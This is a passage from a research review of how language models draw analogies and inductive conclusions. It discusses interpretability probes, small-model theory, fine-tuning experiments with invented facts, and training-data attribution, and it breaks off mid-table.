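No sound study appears to have used sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs to test whether a model's analogies depend on relevant features. The closest attempt is a project page by Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*. They made attribution graphs for five prompts, including "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" and "Fish is to water as bird is to", and found 180 features active in all five. One was automatically labelled "analogies".

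Suppressing the "analogies" feature by itself never changed the model's answer. Alagbe and colleagues then suppressed it together with three other features whose labels mentioned analogies or comparisons:

| Prompt | Normal answer | Answer with all four features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is to France as Berlin is to | Germany | France |
| Paris is to France as Rome is to | Italy | France |
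| Paris is to France as Tokyo is to | Japan | France |
| Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to | school | be |
| Fish is to water as bird is to | air | fish |

They conclude that the four features together carry the relation from the first pair to the second. The answer "France" gives some support for this, because the model seems to have kept the first pair and lost the step to the second. But the answer "be" looks more like a result of general damage. The comparison experiments suppressed only one unrelated feature at a time, so they can't show whether suppressing *any* four features from the same layers would have had a similar effect.

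The 180 shared features are also hard to interpret because all five prompts have the form "X is to Y as Z is to". Features that respond to this wording would appear in every graph, even if they have nothing to do with analogy. Alagbe and colleagues do not report checking whether the model could answer "Germany" after reading only "Berlin is to", a kind of check that Lee and colleagues did for their own problems.

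None of the five prompts contains a spurious similarity that leads to a different answer, so even with better controls they couldn't show whether the model prefers relevant features. The earlier prompt about a blue Mustang could show this, because the Mustang shares its make with one priced car and its colour with another. Researchers could suppress the features for make and for colour separately, and compare each effect with that of suppressing equally active features chosen at random. Suppressing the make features should disrupt the estimate, and suppressing the colour features should change it little.

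## Training experiments on how shared features lead to shared conclusions

Even if that test showed that suppressing the make features disrupts Gemma 2's estimate, researchers still wouldn't know which parts of its training text had led it to connect make with price, because nobody can list all the similarities in that text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a small set of facts that they wrote themselves. They then know which things share a feature, which conclusions the model has never seen, and in what order it learned the facts. They can also retrain the model with one thing changed. But such models and facts are much simpler than real ones.

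### From a sofa to a chair

Xu and colleagues write each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and an attribute. One of their analogies looks like this:

| Part of the analogy | Triple |
|---|---|
| Shared feature of the target | chair, is used for, resting |
| Shared feature of the source | sofa, is used for, resting |
| Projected property of the source | sofa, is classified as, furniture |
| Conclusion | chair, is classified as, furniture |

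The model trains on the first three facts and then has to complete the fourth. The facts never appear together in one prompt, so attention can't carry information from the sofa to the chair. Any connection between them has to come from how training changes the model's parameters.

For their proofs, Xu and colleagues use a small model with one attention layer and an output layer. Each prompt has two tokens, such as "chair" and "is used for". The vectors (lists of numbers) for all entities and relations start at right angles to each other, so the model has no background knowledge before training. The vector for "chair" is no more similar to the one for "sofa" than to the one for "apple".

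### How training aligns the two

The output layer has a list of weights for each possible answer. To get an answer's score, the model multiplies these weights by the numbers in the hidden state and adds up the results. Here is an invented example with only three numbers per state:

| | Before training | After learning "resting" |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 1) |
| Sofa | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 1) |
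| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.99 |

Suppose the weights for "resting" are (0, 0, 1). The chair and the sofa both start with a score of 0 for "resting", and the quickest way to raise it is to move their states in the direction of those weights. Training therefore adds (0, 0, 1) to both states. The states become nearly parallel because the chair and the sofa have the same correct answer, although no training example compares the two.

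The output layer then learns that the sofa is furniture, which it does by adding a multiple of the sofa's state to the weights for "furniture". If these weights change from zero to (0, 0.1, 1), the sofa's score for "furniture" is 1.01 and the chair's is 1.00. An apple, whose state training has moved in some other direction, scores about 0. The model will therefore classify the chair as furniture too. (This leaves out the relation, which also affects the scores.)

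The idea is older than today's language models. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out what happens when a simple network learns that a familiar item i has a new property. If only the weights for the new property change, the network's prediction for another item j is

prediction for j = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the items' hidden states and ‖hᵢ‖ is the length of hᵢ. For the sofa and the chair, this gives 1.00/1.01, or 0.99. In Saxe and colleagues' network, items had similar states early in training and grew apart later. A new property of a pine would therefore first spread to many other living things, and later only to its closest relatives.

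When the model learns all the facts at once, the fact that the sofa is furniture also moves the sofa's state, this time away from the chair's. The result depends on how often each fact appears. Suppose that the two facts about resting each appear κ times as often as the fact about furniture. The chair then moves κ steps towards "resting", while the sofa moves κ steps towards "resting" and one towards "furniture". If these directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity is κ/√(κ² + 1). This rough estimate comes close to what Xu and colleagues measured in a one-layer transformer:

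| κ | Estimated similarity | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

### Why the order of training matters

Xu and colleagues prove three results about analogies in their small model:

1. If the model learns all the facts together, and the shared features appear often enough, it draws every conclusion correctly.
2. If it first learns the shared features and then the projected properties, it also draws every conclusion correctly.
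3. If it first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are for resting, it does no better than guessing.

The results hold with high probability if the lists of numbers are long enough for the number of facts, the parameters start small, and training changes them in small steps. The proofs also assume that the attention layer trains before the output layer.

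The third order fails because the chair's state moves towards "resting" while the sofa's moves towards "furniture", which leaves the two nearly at right angles. The output layer can later learn to predict "resting" from the sofa's existing state, without moving that state closer to the chair's.

The proof's setup favors its conclusion, because the last phase trains only the output layer and so the sofa's state can't move. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with all parameters trainable. The similarity between source and target reached 0.44, but the model still drew only 0.67% of the conclusions correctly. With 100 pairs, guessing would give 1%. This is probably because the weights for "furniture" formed while the sofa's state was still far from the chair's, and moving the sofa's state later doesn't change those weights.

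Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found a related effect in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that models learn to draw such conclusions when they are trained on the implications of facts they have already learned. The models didn't learn to draw them when all the facts came after their implications, as the hypothesis predicts. In both studies, a model can learn every fact and still miss the conclusion because of the order of the training data.

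### Results in larger models

Xu and colleagues also trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on artificial facts and fine-tuned three existing language models on everyday ones, such as the facts about chairs and sofas. The table shows how often each model drew the right conclusion:

| Model | All facts together | Sofa's category last | Sofa's use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
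| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

All four models did worst with the order that the theory predicts will fail. But the results are less clear for Llama and Qwen than for GPT-2, because Llama and Qwen had presumably learned that chairs are furniture before the experiment. Xu and colleagues don't report how often these two models gave the right category before fine-tuning, so the models may have given some of the correct answers without using what they learned about the sofa.

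Forgetting could explain why the order made a difference, which prior knowledge can't easily do. In the last column, the models finish by learning what sofas are used for, and they may partly forget that sofas are furniture. They would then have less to carry over to the chair, even if the two states were well aligned. Retesting the models on the sofa's category at the end would show whether this happened.

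The evidence that alignment causes the success is also limited. Llama's states were slightly more similar after it learned all the facts together than after it learned the category last (0.82 against 0.80), but it drew fewer correct conclusions (73% against 86%). In Qwen-3-8B, the ordinary similarity measure didn't clearly separate the training orders. When Xu and colleagues used only the strongest 20% of certain activations, the worst-performing order again had the lowest similarity. That measure may well be better, but they chose it after the first one had failed.

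Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by inventing the projected property. They fine-tuned models to complete sentences about an imaginary novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. All European places had the same animal, such as a crab, and all Asian places had another, such as a zebra, but the sentences never mentioned continents. The experiment tested whether a model that learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab would also give Munich a crab.

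Mehri and Schütze tried this with 70 relations and 11 models. The models extended the new property much better for some relations than for others. The best predictor of how well a model did this was how well a linear probe could read the shared feature, such as the continent, from its hidden states before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation between these two measures was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, how often the places or other subjects appeared in training text, and the numbers of answers and examples.

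This is still a correlation, but it fits the idea that a new property spreads along similarities already present in the hidden states. The models' mistakes also fit this idea. For example, when a model assigned the zebra to Munich, it was treating Munich as Asian. Such wrong groupings appeared more often among the probe's top answers than among the model's own answers about continents.

### No check for relevance

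In Mehri and Schütze's experiment, the continent really does determine the emblem, so it is a relevant feature. But nothing in the process that Xu and colleagues describe depends on whether the shared feature is relevant. Here are two sets of facts with the same form:

| | Relevant feature | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Bob's car is a 1982 Mustang | Bob's car is red |
| Source | John's car is a 1982 Mustang | John's car is red |
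| Projected property | John's car is worth $3,500 | John's car is worth $3,500 |

In both cases, training would align the two cars and the price would carry over. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an analogical conclusion can be false and that they measure only whether the property carries over. One of their examples describes a pika as a bird with feathers and concludes that a finch is a bird. The conclusion is true, and the mathematics works the same way even though the claims about the pika, a furry relative of rabbits, are false.

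Their artificial data also contain no evidence about relevance. Each shared feature belongs to just one source and one target, so the model gets no examples showing whether other things with that feature have the projected property. To judge whether being used for resting is relevant to being furniture, Davies's reasoner would also want to know whether hammocks and park benches are furniture.

The theorems don't cover a target that shares different features with two sources, but Saxe and colleagues' formula suggests what might happen. The earlier blue Mustang, for example, shares its type with a $3,500 car and its colour with a $9,000 one. If each car's state has one part for its type and another for its colour, and the two parts are equally large, the formula gives 0.5 for each price. If the training text mentions colour more often and the colour part is three times as large, the formula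 gives 0.1 for $3,500 and 0.9 for $9,000. The model would then follow the spurious similarity because people mention colour more often.

In Xu and colleagues' account of two-step reasoning, a small model can get from "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and "Tokyo speaks Japanese" to "John Doe speaks Japanese" only if it also learns "Tokyo is Tokyo". John Doe and Tokyo then share the answer "Tokyo", so their states align and the language carries over. GPT-2 drew 99.7% of such conclusions when it was trained with these extra facts and none without them. The account also implies that a model taught that Tokyo has 14 million inhabitants would wrongly conclude the same of John Doe.

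Large language models make some inferences of this kind, but not all of them. They have learned many other facts about people and cities, so their internal states for the two differ in other respects. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same tendency to associate concepts leads to correct conclusions when the concepts are causally related and to false ones when they are not.

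### Matching positions in two groups

The chair and the sofa share an attribute. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, study analogies between things that share only their position among other things. With invented names, the task looks like this:

| First office | Second office |
|---|---|
| Anna manages Ben | Xavier manages Yusuf |
| Ben trains Carla | Yusuf trains Zoe |
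| Anna pays Carla | Xavier pays Zoe |

The model learns these relations, and that Anna corresponds to Xavier and Ben to Yusuf. It then has to work out who corresponds to Carla. The answer is Zoe, because she has the same relations to the people in her office as Carla has to the people in hers.

The actual task has 20 arbitrary tokens in two groups of ten. Every ordered pair within a group has a randomly chosen relation, and the matching pair in the other group has the same one. A special token, f, stands for "corresponds to". A transformer with one layer and one attention head trains on 90% of the correspondences and has to predict the rest. This basic setting has only ten correspondences, so each run tests just one, and the reported accuracy is an average over three runs. Versions with more tokens test more correspondences.

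Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine two relations, such as finding who is trained by the person Anna manages. During training, the model first memorised the facts, then learned to combine relations, and only later learned to find correspondences. With more entities, the last step took even longer relative to the other two.

Whether analogy appeared at all depended heavily on the conditions:

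| Condition | Analogy appeared | Analogy failed or was less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0; sooner at 0.01 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 128 and 256 | 64 (almost never), 512 (less reliable) |
| Different relations | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correspondences held out | 10% | 90% |

Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, often discourages memorisation. Some weight decay helped and too much prevented analogy, but the model could still combine relations at the highest setting. Larger models were consistently better at combining relations, but not at analogy. Deeper models did worse at first but did well once Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the size of the training steps, so depth itself was not the obstacle.

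The effect of the number of relations makes sense because the relations are the only information the model has. Each group has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 possible relations, nearly every pair has its own, so a relation identifies a position. With 100, many pairs share a relation, so positions are harder to tell apart. In one setting with 1,000 relations, the model learned to find correspondences and then gradually lost the ability as training continued.

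### Measuring whether the groups line up

To see how the model solves the task, Minegishi and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which measures how far apart connected items are:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if entities i and j correspond and 0 if they don't. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between corresponding entities. Suppose the three people in the first office stay at the same positions while training moves the other three:

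| Pair | First person | Second person before | Squared distance | Second person after | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Xavier | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Ben, Yusuf | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | 5 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Carla, Zoe | (0, 2) | (4, 1) | 17 | (1, 3) | 2 |

With each pair counted once, the energy falls from 32 to 6. The second office then has the same layout as the first, shifted by (1, 1). If the token f has the value (1, 1), the model can find Carla's counterpart by addition: (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3), which is Zoe.

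Minegishi and colleagues think their transformer's attention head copies information about Carla to the position of f, where the model adds it to the information already there. During training, before the model became good at analogy, the energy fell substantially and attention from f to the source entity tended to rise. The direction from source to target became more parallel to f as accuracy improved.

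One simple explanation for why the two layouts come to match is that relations also work by addition. If "manages" adds the same list m in both offices, then Ben = Anna + m and Yusuf = Xavier + m. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives Yusuf − Ben = Xavier − Anna, so the same shift takes Anna to Xavier and Ben to Yusuf. This is only a possibility, since Minegishi and colleagues show that f works roughly by addition but don't show that the other relations do.

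Energy alone doesn't show that addition will work. If the second office were shifted by (3, 3), addition would work just as well, but the energy would be 54, higher than before training. Halving all the numbers would cut the energy to a quarter without changing the layout. Minegishi and colleagues note that the lists can keep growing after the model has learned the task, which raises the energy slightly. Their measure of whether the shifts are parallel to f is therefore more direct evidence.

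### Similar signs in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They didn't train these models further, but put a small version of the task in the prompt:

- First group: 1 a 2, 1 b 3
- Second group: 6 a 4, 6 b 7
- Correspondences: 1 ~ 6, 3 ~ ?

The correct answer is 7, because 7 is related to 6 as 3 is to 1. In the actual prompt, each number was part of a marker that identified it as an entity. With these markers, Gemma 2 2B gave 7 a probability of 74%. Without them, the probability fell to 9%, and 6 became more likely than 7. The relations were the same in both prompts, so the model's success depended partly on the notation.

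In both Gemma models, the energy between corresponding entities fell in the later layers, while the probability of the right answer rose. A similar change took place in the small transformer during training. Minegishi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama models, and in Gemma 2 9B on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* and also found that several language models arrange distant domains in matching ways.

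For Gemma, though, the fall in energy may not be specific to analogy. If the states of all the entities moved closer together in the later layers, the energy between corresponding entities would fall too. Minegishi and colleagues don't report the energy between entities that don't correspond, such as 3 and 4, which would help rule this out.

The model could also get the answer by matching positions, because 3 is the last number in the first group and 7 is the last in the second. The versions with more entities allow the same shortcut. They also list all the other correspondences, so the model could answer with the one entity left over. Asking for the counterpart of 2, which is 4, would be a simple check.

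Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational and suggest activation patching as a next step. They also note that the two groups match perfectly in the main task, while real analogies are often partial. When they replaced some relations in one group with random ones, accuracy fell steadily. Removing relations from both groups also made analogy harder, and eventually impossible.

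Another limitation is that the token f cues the model to look for a counterpart. People who notice an analogy usually have no such cue. The model could still learn the task without f, but learning was harder and accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

### Shared attributes and shared positions

The two studies use "analogy" for different things:

| | Xu and colleagues | Minegishi and colleagues |
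|---|---|---|
| What source and target share | An attribute, such as being used for resting | A position among other entities |
| How their states are related | Nearly parallel to each other | Separated by the same shift as other pairs |
| What the model concludes | The target has the source's property | The target is the source's counterpart |

The conclusions explain the difference in the states. The chair and the sofa should get the same answer, so it helps if their states are nearly identical. Carla and Zoe need distinct states because Ben trains one of them and Yusuf trains the other. If their states were identical, the model would confuse the two offices.

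Minegishi and colleagues' task is closer to Gentner's structure-mapping theory, in which the source and target need not resemble each other. But the task only involves matching the source to the target, not carrying a new conclusion from one to the other, so there is no conclusion to which their shared features could be relevant.

It would arise if the model then learned that Carla had received a bonus. With the numbers above, Saxe and colleagues' formula predicts 1.5 for Zoe, 0.5 for Xavier and Yusuf, and 0 for Anna and Ben, so the model would be most likely to give Zoe a bonus too. That would be reasonable if everyone in Carla's position gets one, but not if Carla got hers for winning the office raffle, and the formula gives the same numbers in both cases.

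## Experiments that vary a model's background knowledge

Anyone who knows how raffles work has a reason not to expect Zoe to get a bonus just because Carla won one in a raffle. Language models' training data also covers raffles, so the models might be able to use the same reason. To find out whether they do, researchers can keep the form of an inference fixed and vary the model's background knowledge of the subject.

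### One true link and four arbitrary ones

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The people fell into five groups, and the same two facts were true of everyone in a group, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The models saw both facts for a fifth of the people in each group, and only the first fact for the rest. The models then had to predict the missing fact.

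In one version, the cities and languages matched as they do in the real world. In another, Huang and colleagues re-paired them, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The other three versions linked unrelated facts, such as a person's sport and their music.

The researchers measured the mean rank of the right answer. They ranked all the candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, starting from 0 for the most probable. If the right answer came first for half of the people and third for the other half, the mean rank would be (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

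| Model | City and language, true | City and language, re-paired | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

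If the candidates were just the five first facts and the five second facts, a random order would give a mean rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a language would average 2. Gemma's 0.19 therefore means it nearly always ranked the false language first. Qwen's 4.55 is no better than a random order, but its standard error over three runs was 2.33, so the runs must have differed greatly. Of the 20 results for arbitrary links, 17 are below 2, though a few only slightly.

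Prior knowledge seems to make a true link easier to learn, but models can learn an arbitrary link without it. Gemma learned one even when it contradicted its prior knowledge. The first conclusion is less certain because the models may not have had to learn the true link from the examples. They already associated Paris with French, so the new fact that someone lives in Paris might have been enough to infer that the person speaks French. Repeating the test without examples that give both a person's city and language would show how much those examples contributed.

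Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, but the training data give some support for them. The models learned a link from as few as four examples per group. If four people in Paris all code in Java, and the pattern is as regular in four other places, Davies's reasoner might suspect that place determines programming language among these people, while Hesse's would want a cause. Both should need more evidence for a link between sport and music than for one between city and language, so it would be useful to measure how many examples a model needs before it extends each link.

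### Why training links the two facts

Huang and colleagues explain the arbitrary links with a small model that has a single attention layer. One matrix in the model maps each person to intermediate numbers, and a second turns those numbers into scores for the answers. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, tends to find solutions that fit the training facts with small weights.

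Here is a simplified example. Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, and Raul lives in Paris. The model has to give each of these three facts a score of 1, but the training data leave the score x for Raul and Java open:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

If x is 1, the model needs only one intermediate number. Alice and Raul each set it to 1, and it adds 1 to the scores of both Paris and Java. This takes four weights of 1, and their squares add up to 4. If x is 0, the model needs a second intermediate number to separate Raul from Java. In general, the smallest possible sum of squares is

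2√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|),

which is 4.47 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when x is 1. The solution with the smallest weights therefore has Raul coding in Java.

If the model instead stored every score in a single matrix, the sum would be 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0. Such a model can represent the same answers, but minimizing the sum does not lead it to link the two facts. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 80 people in 20 groups. Both learned the training facts perfectly, but only the model with two matrices predicted the missing ones.

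They also prove how strong the link has to be. If the right answer beats every other by at least 1 on the training facts, then on the missing facts it wins by at least

min(√(m/n), 1),

where m is the number of people in each group with both facts and n is the number with only the first. With a fifth of the people in the first category, that is √(1/4) = 0.5. A single person with both facts is enough to make it positive.

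These calculations would be the same if Java were French, so it doesn't matter whether one fact is relevant to the other. The same was true in Xu and colleagues' account of the chair and the sofa. The proof assumes that the model always attends equally to the person and the relation, and it doesn't cover the five large models. Those models also start with pretrained weights, which probably explains why they had so little difficulty with the true link.

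### Giving a model new categories

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) created the background knowledge themselves, whereas Huang and colleagues used the knowledge models already had. They invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a small tree, like a family tree of species. Things on neighbouring branches shared more properties, which also had nonsense names. They mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, without mentioning the tree.

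They also gave one of the eight things a new property and tested whether the models would extend it to that thing's closest relative. They compared the probability that the models assigned to the relative having this property with the probabilities for other new properties, which belonged to more distant things. The models favoured the close relative's property. When the researchers repeated the training without the shared properties, the difference disappeared, so the shared properties must have caused it.

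In a further experiment, the models learned only the shared properties in training, and the prompt introduced the new ones. The models still extended a new property within the category they had learned. This is good evidence that a model can use background knowledge to determine how far to extend a property, because the prompt didn't specify which things were alike.

The prompt could also override a model's background knowledge. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on a tree in which one item was most closely related to a second, then wrote prompts in which it shared more properties with a third. As the researchers repeated the new grouping in the prompt, the models came to favour the third item. Further training changed the grouping less effectively. Models that learned one tree and then a conflicting one learned the second less well than models that learned it from scratch.

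When all the models were trained on the same amount of data about the tree, the larger ones extended the new property less selectively. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts quickly and so have less need to group things. Models first trained on more ordinary text did better.

The researchers acknowledge that real categories depend on the property being considered, but in these experiments every property followed the same tree. The models could therefore succeed by learning which things are similar, without learning when that similarity is relevant.

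### When the property should change the answer

Heit and Rubinstein's participants did take the property into account. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tried a few questions of this kind on GPT-4. Their main experiments used only a blank "property P". In an appendix, they asked which of two sources gave a better reason for a conclusion about a specific property:

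| Conclusion | Stronger source for people | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks have livers with two chambers | Chickens | Chickens |
| Hawks gather large amounts of food at once | Tigers | Chickens |
| Mosquitoes have respiratory cells that need carbon dioxide | Ladybugs | Ladybugs |
| Mosquitoes move at twice their body length per second after eating | Vampire bats | Ladybugs |
| German shepherds can bite through wire | Poodles | Dobermanns |
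| Hippos have skin tougher than most synthetic fibres | House cats | Elephants |

GPT-4 chose the more similar animal every time, so it agreed with people on the two questions where overall similarity is a good guide and disagreed on the other four. Similarity can fail as a guide even when both animals are dogs. If a poodle can bite through wire, a stronger dog surely can too, but a Dobermann's success is weaker evidence about other breeds.

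Six questions with one answer each are only weak evidence, and this version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023. GPT-4 didn't always follow similarity. With a blank property, it judged bananas a better reason than mice for a conclusion about monkeys, and it mentioned that monkeys eat bananas. It could use causal knowledge about two categories, but on these questions it didn't change which knowledge it used when the property changed.

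A model can also choose correctly but give a false reason. The older GPT-3.5 chose vampire bats as the better source for the mosquitoes' speed, as people do, but its written reason was that vampire bats are closely related to mosquitoes.

GPT-4 may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge but not used it. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) provides some evidence that it had related knowledge. The paper studies the difference between properties that things have because of what they are and properties that merely tend to accompany them. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the truth of "airplanes have wings" at 2.9, and at 2.6 when the sentence added "because they are airplanes". Adding the same words to "airplanes have passengers" lowered the rating from 1.8 to 0.6.

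Across 208 such statements, GPT-4's ratings separated the two kinds of property even after the researchers controlled for how common each property was. GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated them. Six smaller models mostly failed, but the researchers measured the similarity of those models' internal representations rather than asking for ratings, so the comparison with GPT-4 isn't entirely fair. The study tested only whether statements were true, not whether GPT-4 would use the distinction to decide which properties to carry over to a new case.

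*Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (2024) also suggests that models have knowledge that they don't fully use in their answers. It reports that leading language models failed to reproduce the patterns of human inference when used alone. Combining the models' representations with psychologists' theories of inference reproduced several of those patterns.

Choosing a substitute for a missing tool also requires judging which properties matter. In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 questions about choosing substitutes. One asks how to carry water without a glass. Its four options are a plate and a fork, which are associated with glasses but don't hold water well, a swimming cap, which holds water well but is unrelated to glasses, and an irrelevant item. A solver who relies on association would probably choose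 the plate or the fork.

People chose the suitable object 85.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 38.7% and OpenAI's later GPT-4o 74.5%. Prompting GPT-4o to evaluate each option separately first raised its score to 85.0%. The instruction added no facts about the objects, so GPT-4o must already have had some knowledge it wasn't using. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that the swimming cap was waterproof and could hold water, but chose the cap only 10% of the time.

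But each set of objects appeared with only one task. Gjerde and colleagues could make the test stricter by keeping the objects and changing the task to serving sandwiches. The plate would then be the right choice, and being waterproof would no longer matter.

### Adding relevant knowledge to the prompt

If a model fails because it lacks knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help. *KnowledgePrompts* (Wijesiriwardene et al., 2025) tested this on four-term analogies. Giving models knowledge targeted at the problem helped more than giving them solved examples or structured knowledge, but the best model still got only 55% right.

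Targeted knowledge can help a model by supplying a missing fact or by pointing out which relation matters. For example, telling a model that Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion* supplies a fact if the model didn't know it. If the model already knew, the statement still points out that authorship is the relation to look for, and finding the relation is most of what solving this kind of problem requires. To separate these effects, researchers could test another true fact about the same pair, such as that Austen was alive when she finished the book. If the model already knows both facts and only the first helps, the benefit comes from identifying the relation.

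*From Prototypical to Relational* (Das and Balke, 2025) tested models with and without added knowledge. It made the choice of relation harder by using pairs that share several relations and offering four plausible answers to each question. Models such as GPT-4 did well on measures of overall similarity and typicality but consistently did worse at matching fine-grained relations. The researchers used GPT-4 to help rank the relations by salience, but a salient relation isn't necessarily relevant. When someone compares two cars for sale, for example, colour may be the first thing they notice even if it doesn't matter to the decision.

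Another approach has the model supply the knowledge itself. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), models first write hints about causes and about which aspects of the stories matter for the analogy. The researchers then ask the original question again with these hints added, using the same 18 stories as Webb and colleagues. Because the hints come from the model, any improvement would have to come from the model using its knowledge better. Wrong hints, however, might make a spurious similarity more persuasive.

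### Tracing a conclusion to training documents

When the knowledge isn't in the prompt, it has to come from training. Training-data attribution tries to identify the documents that influenced a particular output. The basic idea is to ask whether one more training step on a document would make the output more likely. For a small step of size η,

change in log P(answer) ≈ η · (g_document · g_answer).

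Each g is a gradient. It lists how much the log probability of the document or the answer would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Suppose a model has two parameters and the answer's gradient is (2, −1). A document with gradient (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5, so training on it would make the answer more likely. A document with gradient (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 = 0, so training on it would leave the answer's probability almost unchanged. Influence functions, a common family of methods, refine this score to account for the rest of the training data.

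We could apply this to the blue Mustang, which shares its make with a $3,500 car and its colour with a $9,000 one. Many documents about cars would make both prices more likely, so we should score each document by its effect on the *difference* between the two log probabilities. If documents about the value of particular car models scored highest, that would suggest that the model had learned from them to rely on make. To check, we would have to retrain the model without those documents and see whether its answer changed.

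The documents might not mention cars. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models reason with procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something, from their training text. If so, a model's estimate of a Mustang's price might depend on documents that show how to value a house by comparing it with similar houses nearby, and a search for documents about Mustangs would miss them.

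*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) separates documents that state a fact from documents that influence a model's prediction of it. The two sets differ, but they become more alike as models grow and train on more text. This is encouraging for simple facts but less helpful for analogies, because a model may learn that make matters from thousands of advertisements that never state it.

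Attribution also has practical limits. Earlier studies of the main stage of training used either small models or very few questions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites work that found influence functions fragile in deep networks. Outside researchers can't apply these methods to models such as GPT-4, whose training data are not public. Even a perfect method would show only where a model got an idea. If the most influential document were a forum post claiming that red cars always sell for more, we would still have to check whether that was true.

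Sobotka and colleagues' experiment could be used to test attribution methods, because we know what happens without the sentences about shared properties. A reliable method should give those sentences high scores when a model extends a new property to a close relative.

### Telling the model which feature matters

A more direct test is to state in the prompt which feature settles the question. Suppose that we add one of two statements to the prompt about the blue Mustang:

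- In this town, make alone settles a car's price, and colour makes no difference.
- In this town, colour alone settles a car's price, and make makes no difference.

The right answer is $3,500 with the first statement and $9,000 with the second. Both statements mention both features, so a model can't succeed by using whichever feature the prompt names. The wording needs care because "colour does not settle the price" would leave open that colour has some effect, while "makes no difference" rules this out. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) reports that small differences in wording of this kind, such as "all bears" instead of "some bears", constrain the inferences of models trained on images and text much as they do people's.

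If the answer changes, researchers can look for the internal variable that represents which feature determines the price. They could use distributed alignment search, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for category membership. Copying the variable's value from a prompt with the second statement into a prompt with the first should change the answer from $3,500 to $9,000.

The prompt that supplies the variable should have different prices and list the cars in the opposite order:

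| | First car | Second car | What settles the price | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to change | Red Mustang, $3,500 | Blue pickup, $9,000 | Make | $3,500 |
| Prompt that supplies the variable | Blue pickup, $7,000 | Red Mustang, $4,000 | Colour | $7,000 |

If the swap transfers the rule about colour, the new answer will be $9,000. If it transfers the finished answer, the new answer will be $7,000. If it transfers only "use the first car", the answer will stay at $3,500. The researchers should also learn the variable from other objects, such as houses or invented gadgets, to check that it isn't specific to cars.

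The answer and the variable may not change together:

| | Answer changes with the statement | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
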